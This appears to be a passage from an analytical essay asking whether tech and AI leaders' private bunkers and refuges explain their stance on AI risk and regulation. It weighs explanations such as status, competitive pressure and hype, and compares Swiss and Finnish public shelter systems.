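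Thiel went further than Zuckerberg, using closed-door lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October to accuse Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting public fear of AI. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel presents regulation as a step towards a "one world government". He also said that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety research, had "brainwashed" many people working on AI.

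These four responses do not show that having a refuge makes people neglect AI risk. Of the three men with a refuge or an exit plan, Zuckerberg and Thiel opposed a slowdown and Altman supported it, as did Musk, who has no confirmed refuge. One different response would change the pattern considerably. If Altman had disagreed with Amodei, all three men with a refuge or an exit plan would have opposed a slowdown, and if Thiel had agreed, only Zuckerberg would have opposed it.

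Even a perfect match between owning a refuge and behaving carelessly would be weak evidence among only six people. If three owned refuges and three did not, there would be 20 ways to choose which three behaved carelessly, so the careless three would be exactly the owners by chance one time in 20. Comparing the six by age, religion and taste in houses would probably reveal another trait that matched equally well. Journalists also chose these people because they were famous, and several became famous partly by building AI.

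There is also no proper comparison group of equally rich AI company leaders who hold similar views about the danger but have made no preparations. Amodei may come closest, since no public report describes him having a refuge, yet Anthropic builds some of the most powerful AI systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September after working at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Gulf News. If leaders without a known refuge also race to build powerful AI, refuges are not needed to explain why the others do.

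### Other explanations

People who are suspicious of the refuges see a link between owning one and the fact that some owners build AI quickly or oppose regulation. But the ownership and the behavior may have separate causes.

| Explanation | What it might explain | What one would expect to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prudence | The refuge | Supplies for several kinds of disaster | Altman's 2016 list fits |
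| Taste for remote property | The refuge | Owners go there for pleasure and keep it when fears fade | Altman spends weekends at his ranch |
| Tax | The refuge | Purchases that follow changes in tax law | Weak; no owner has mentioned tax |
| Status | The refuge | Owners show it to their friends, who copy it | Builders and Rushkoff describe this |
| Fear of crowds | The refuge | Guards and safe rooms at every home | Fits Zuckerberg well |
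| Competitive pressure | Building AI quickly | Leaders with and without refuges race alike | Altman's 2015 email fits |
| Hype | Talk of danger | Leaders publicise their bunkers | Mostly the opposite |

Status may be a bigger motive for these projects than their secrecy suggests. Jon Harris, who builds safe rooms, compared them to sports cars and expensive watches when he spoke to Baxter. Rushkoff says that billionaires showed him their plans "not with horror but glee", and that many think of their refuges as holiday homes with well-protected rooms underneath (BBC Science Focus' *Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers*). People who enjoy their bunkers in this way may never have worked out whether the bunkers would save them, so owning one doesn't necessarily make them feel safe enough to neglect AI risk.

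The hype explanation is somewhat plausible for talk of AGI. Vince Lynch, who runs the Californian company IV.AI, told the BBC that such talk was "great marketing" because investors want to fund whoever is building the smartest thing that has ever existed. A bunker would strengthen that message, but a leader who wanted the publicity would be unlikely to call it a basement, as Zuckerberg did, or deny having one, as Altman did.

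Competitive pressure probably explains much more of how AI companies behave than private refuges do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would cost the head of an AI company $20 billion. Slowing down alone would cost this person $1 billion and cut the chance of a disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, because rivals would carry on. That reduction is worth $20 million to them. If every company slowed down, the cost to the same person might be $250 million and the chance might fall by two points, which is worth $400 million. In this example, a leader without a refuge would refuse to slow down alone but would support a coordinated slowdown.

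A refuge that prevented half the loss would halve both benefits, to $10 million and $200 million. The leader would still race, but would now also oppose a coordinated slowdown. Attitudes to coordination are therefore better evidence than racing about the effect of refuges, but still not very good evidence, because a leader gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown until other companies agree to one. Forlini (2026) argues in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that coordinated efforts fail if one party does not comply, and regards Zuckerberg as that party. Altman and Musk may therefore never have to slow down as they said they would.

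Private documents could help separate these explanations. An owner's email telling an architect to plan for an AI disaster would count against taste and status as explanations, and one saying that the company could take more risks because the family was safe would be direct evidence of neglect. Such documents sometimes become public, as Altman's 2015 email did through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

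It would also help to see how people behave when they gain or lose a refuge. If refuges cause neglect, Thiel should have taken more interest in preventing disasters after a council panel refused permission for his lodge in 2022. Instead, his opposition to AI regulation has become louder. But he had other places to go, and the lodge may never have been meant as a refuge.

### Insulation from harm

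After his meeting in the desert, Rushkoff concluded that the five men were trying to work out whether they could earn enough money to protect themselves from the damage they did by earning it, a problem he calls the "insulation equation". He compares this to building a car that can go fast enough to escape its own exhaust. He thinks the wish to get away from other people comes first and the disaster is partly an excuse, which would explain why the men talked so much about sovereignty and autonomy.

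AI fits Rushkoff's argument better than most of the dangers the men had in mind, such as solar storms, which they had not caused. A founder who gets rich from a system that may destroy millions of jobs, and spends some of the money on a refuge from the unrest, is doing what Rushkoff describes, even if the founder means well.

The argument is weaker as an account of motives. Rushkoff generalises from a few conversations, and his theory is hard to test because he counts both fear and glee as evidence for it. It also does not explain why Musk donated early to safety research or why Sutskever spent half his time on it, since people who only wanted to insulate themselves would have spent that money and time on something else.

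Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor (2025) turn a similar idea into a political argument in *The rise of end times fascism*. They write that the world's most powerful people are preparing for an end that "they themselves are frenetically accelerating". They see bunkers and plans for Mars colonies and privately run cities as versions of one project, in which a chosen few survive and owe nothing to everyone else. They extend this argument to governments that treat a rich country as a bunker and expel the people they do not want. They also quote the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who calls the dream of colonising Mars a moral hazard because it lets people imagine they could ruin the Earth and survive.

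Their best argument is that the leaders of these industries fear government limits on their business more than they fear collapse. Thiel's lectures the following year fit this almost exactly, as does Musk's time in the Trump administration. They note that Musk helped to cut whole regulatory agencies after years of warning about AI. Their later book, *End Times Fascism*, adds "job-consuming AI" to the harms the rich are preparing to protect themselves from.

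However, their essay groups together people who disagree. It describes effective altruism as another belief of the same elite, but Thiel treats it as an enemy because its supporters want to slow AI down. The essay also calls his lodge at Wānaka a "luxury survivalist compound", although the plans were for 30 guests. For now, the September endorsements of a slowdown also count against the claim that AI leaders fear only regulation, but the leaders' companies have not yet had to give anything up.

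These shelters also cost too little, relative to their owners' wealth, to suggest that the owners have given up on a shared future. For someone with $200 billion, a $5 million shelter like Zuckerberg's is equivalent to $5 for a household with $200,000. Families take small precautions, such as buying a smoke alarm, without giving up on their neighborhood. The whole $300 million estate would be equivalent to about $300 for that household, which is less than many people spend on home insurance in a year.

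Some of the people who prepare for catastrophe have also warned the public about AI. Altman has done so for more than a decade, and he says his preparations would not help if AGI went wrong. His warnings do little to excuse his continuing to build the technology, but they suggest that he is not relying on a ranch to protect him from it.

### What bunkers prove in an argument

Bunkers don't prove that insiders expect a disaster, though people who are worried about AI sometimes cite them as proof. The BBC, for example, took Sutskever's remark as a sign that many of the people building advanced AI "seem deeply afraid" of it. Bunkers also don't prove that insiders expect to be spared, which is the conclusion critics of the industry more often draw.

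A very rich person can have good reason to buy a shelter even if they think a disaster is extremely unlikely. Someone who would pay $10 billion to survive should be willing to spend $5 million on a shelter that improves their chance of surviving by one in 2,000.

Refuges are also common among billionaires who are not especially afraid of AI, so owning one is weak evidence that an AI leader expects a disaster. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI leaders, 20 expect a disaster. If 60% of those 20 and 40% of the other 80 own refuges, then 12 of the owners expect a disaster and 32 do not. Learning that a leader owns a refuge would therefore raise the chance that they expect a disaster only from 20% to 27%. The increase would be similarly small whenever both groups buy refuges at similar rates.

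Insiders' own statements, such as Altman's and Amodei's, are better evidence of what they think than guesses about private bunkers. Coxon, who had worked at two leading AI companies, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade, though he was speaking for colleagues who might disagree with him.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because people can buy protection without trusting it to work. Sutskever wanted his bunker for protection from governments, and Altman thinks his own preparations would be useless against a hostile AI.

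The two conclusions also fit together badly, because people who are certain that AI will kill everyone have little reason to buy a bunker.

### Protection for everyone

Baxter argues that the more the very rich spend on private fortresses, the less incentive they have to strengthen public protection. Switzerland and Finland largely avoid this problem by requiring shelters by law. Swiss homebuilders must provide shelter places or pay a fee towards public ones, which is why the country has more places than people. Finland requires a shelter in most new buildings with over 1,200 square metres of floor space. It has about 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Many are car parks or sports halls in normal times, and their owners must be able to get them ready within 72 hours.

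These shelters would help if an AI crisis led to a war, because they protect against blast and fallout. They are designed for stays of days or weeks, so they would not make up for a lasting loss of farms and power stations. They would not help against a seizure of power, since the government controls them, and they would do no better than private bunkers against a hostile AI.

Public shelters avoid some of the weaknesses of private ones. Most people have a place near home, so they do not need a plane or a visa. Guards have less reason to seize a shelter that already has room for their families, and a desperate crowd is less likely to gather at the door.

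Shared protection could create moral hazard too. Some opponents of the American shelter programme in the 1960s feared that it would make leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. But a public shelter saves many lives if war comes anyway, while a private one leaves almost everybody as exposed as before.

In a long infrastructure collapse, food would be more useful than concrete walls. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' worth of staple foods, and the Finnish state stores at least six months' worth of grain. These reserves hold much less food per person than the Kansas silo, but they would also feed the engineers, drivers and nurses who could end the collapse, so people might not need years of supplies.

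JC Cole, who tried to sell shares in guarded farms, told Rushkoff that preparing for a calamity takes the same measures as preventing one. He complained that most American egg farmers buy their chicks and could not raise their own, which makes them as dependent on long supply chains as the cities are. His claim is too broad to cover AI, because local food production will not keep a powerful AI system under control. It is more convincing for unrest, because people with enough to eat have less reason to attack their neighbours.

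On Kauai, for example, a year's supply of grain for the island's 70,000 or so residents would cost about $17 million, less than 6% of the estimated cost of Zuckerberg's estate. A person can live for a year on about 240 kilograms of grain, though not healthily, so the island would need about 17,000 tonnes, at an assumed $1,000 a tonne including shipping. Storing the grain and replacing it every few years would cost extra. The stockpile would also protect the estate by keeping its neighbours fed.
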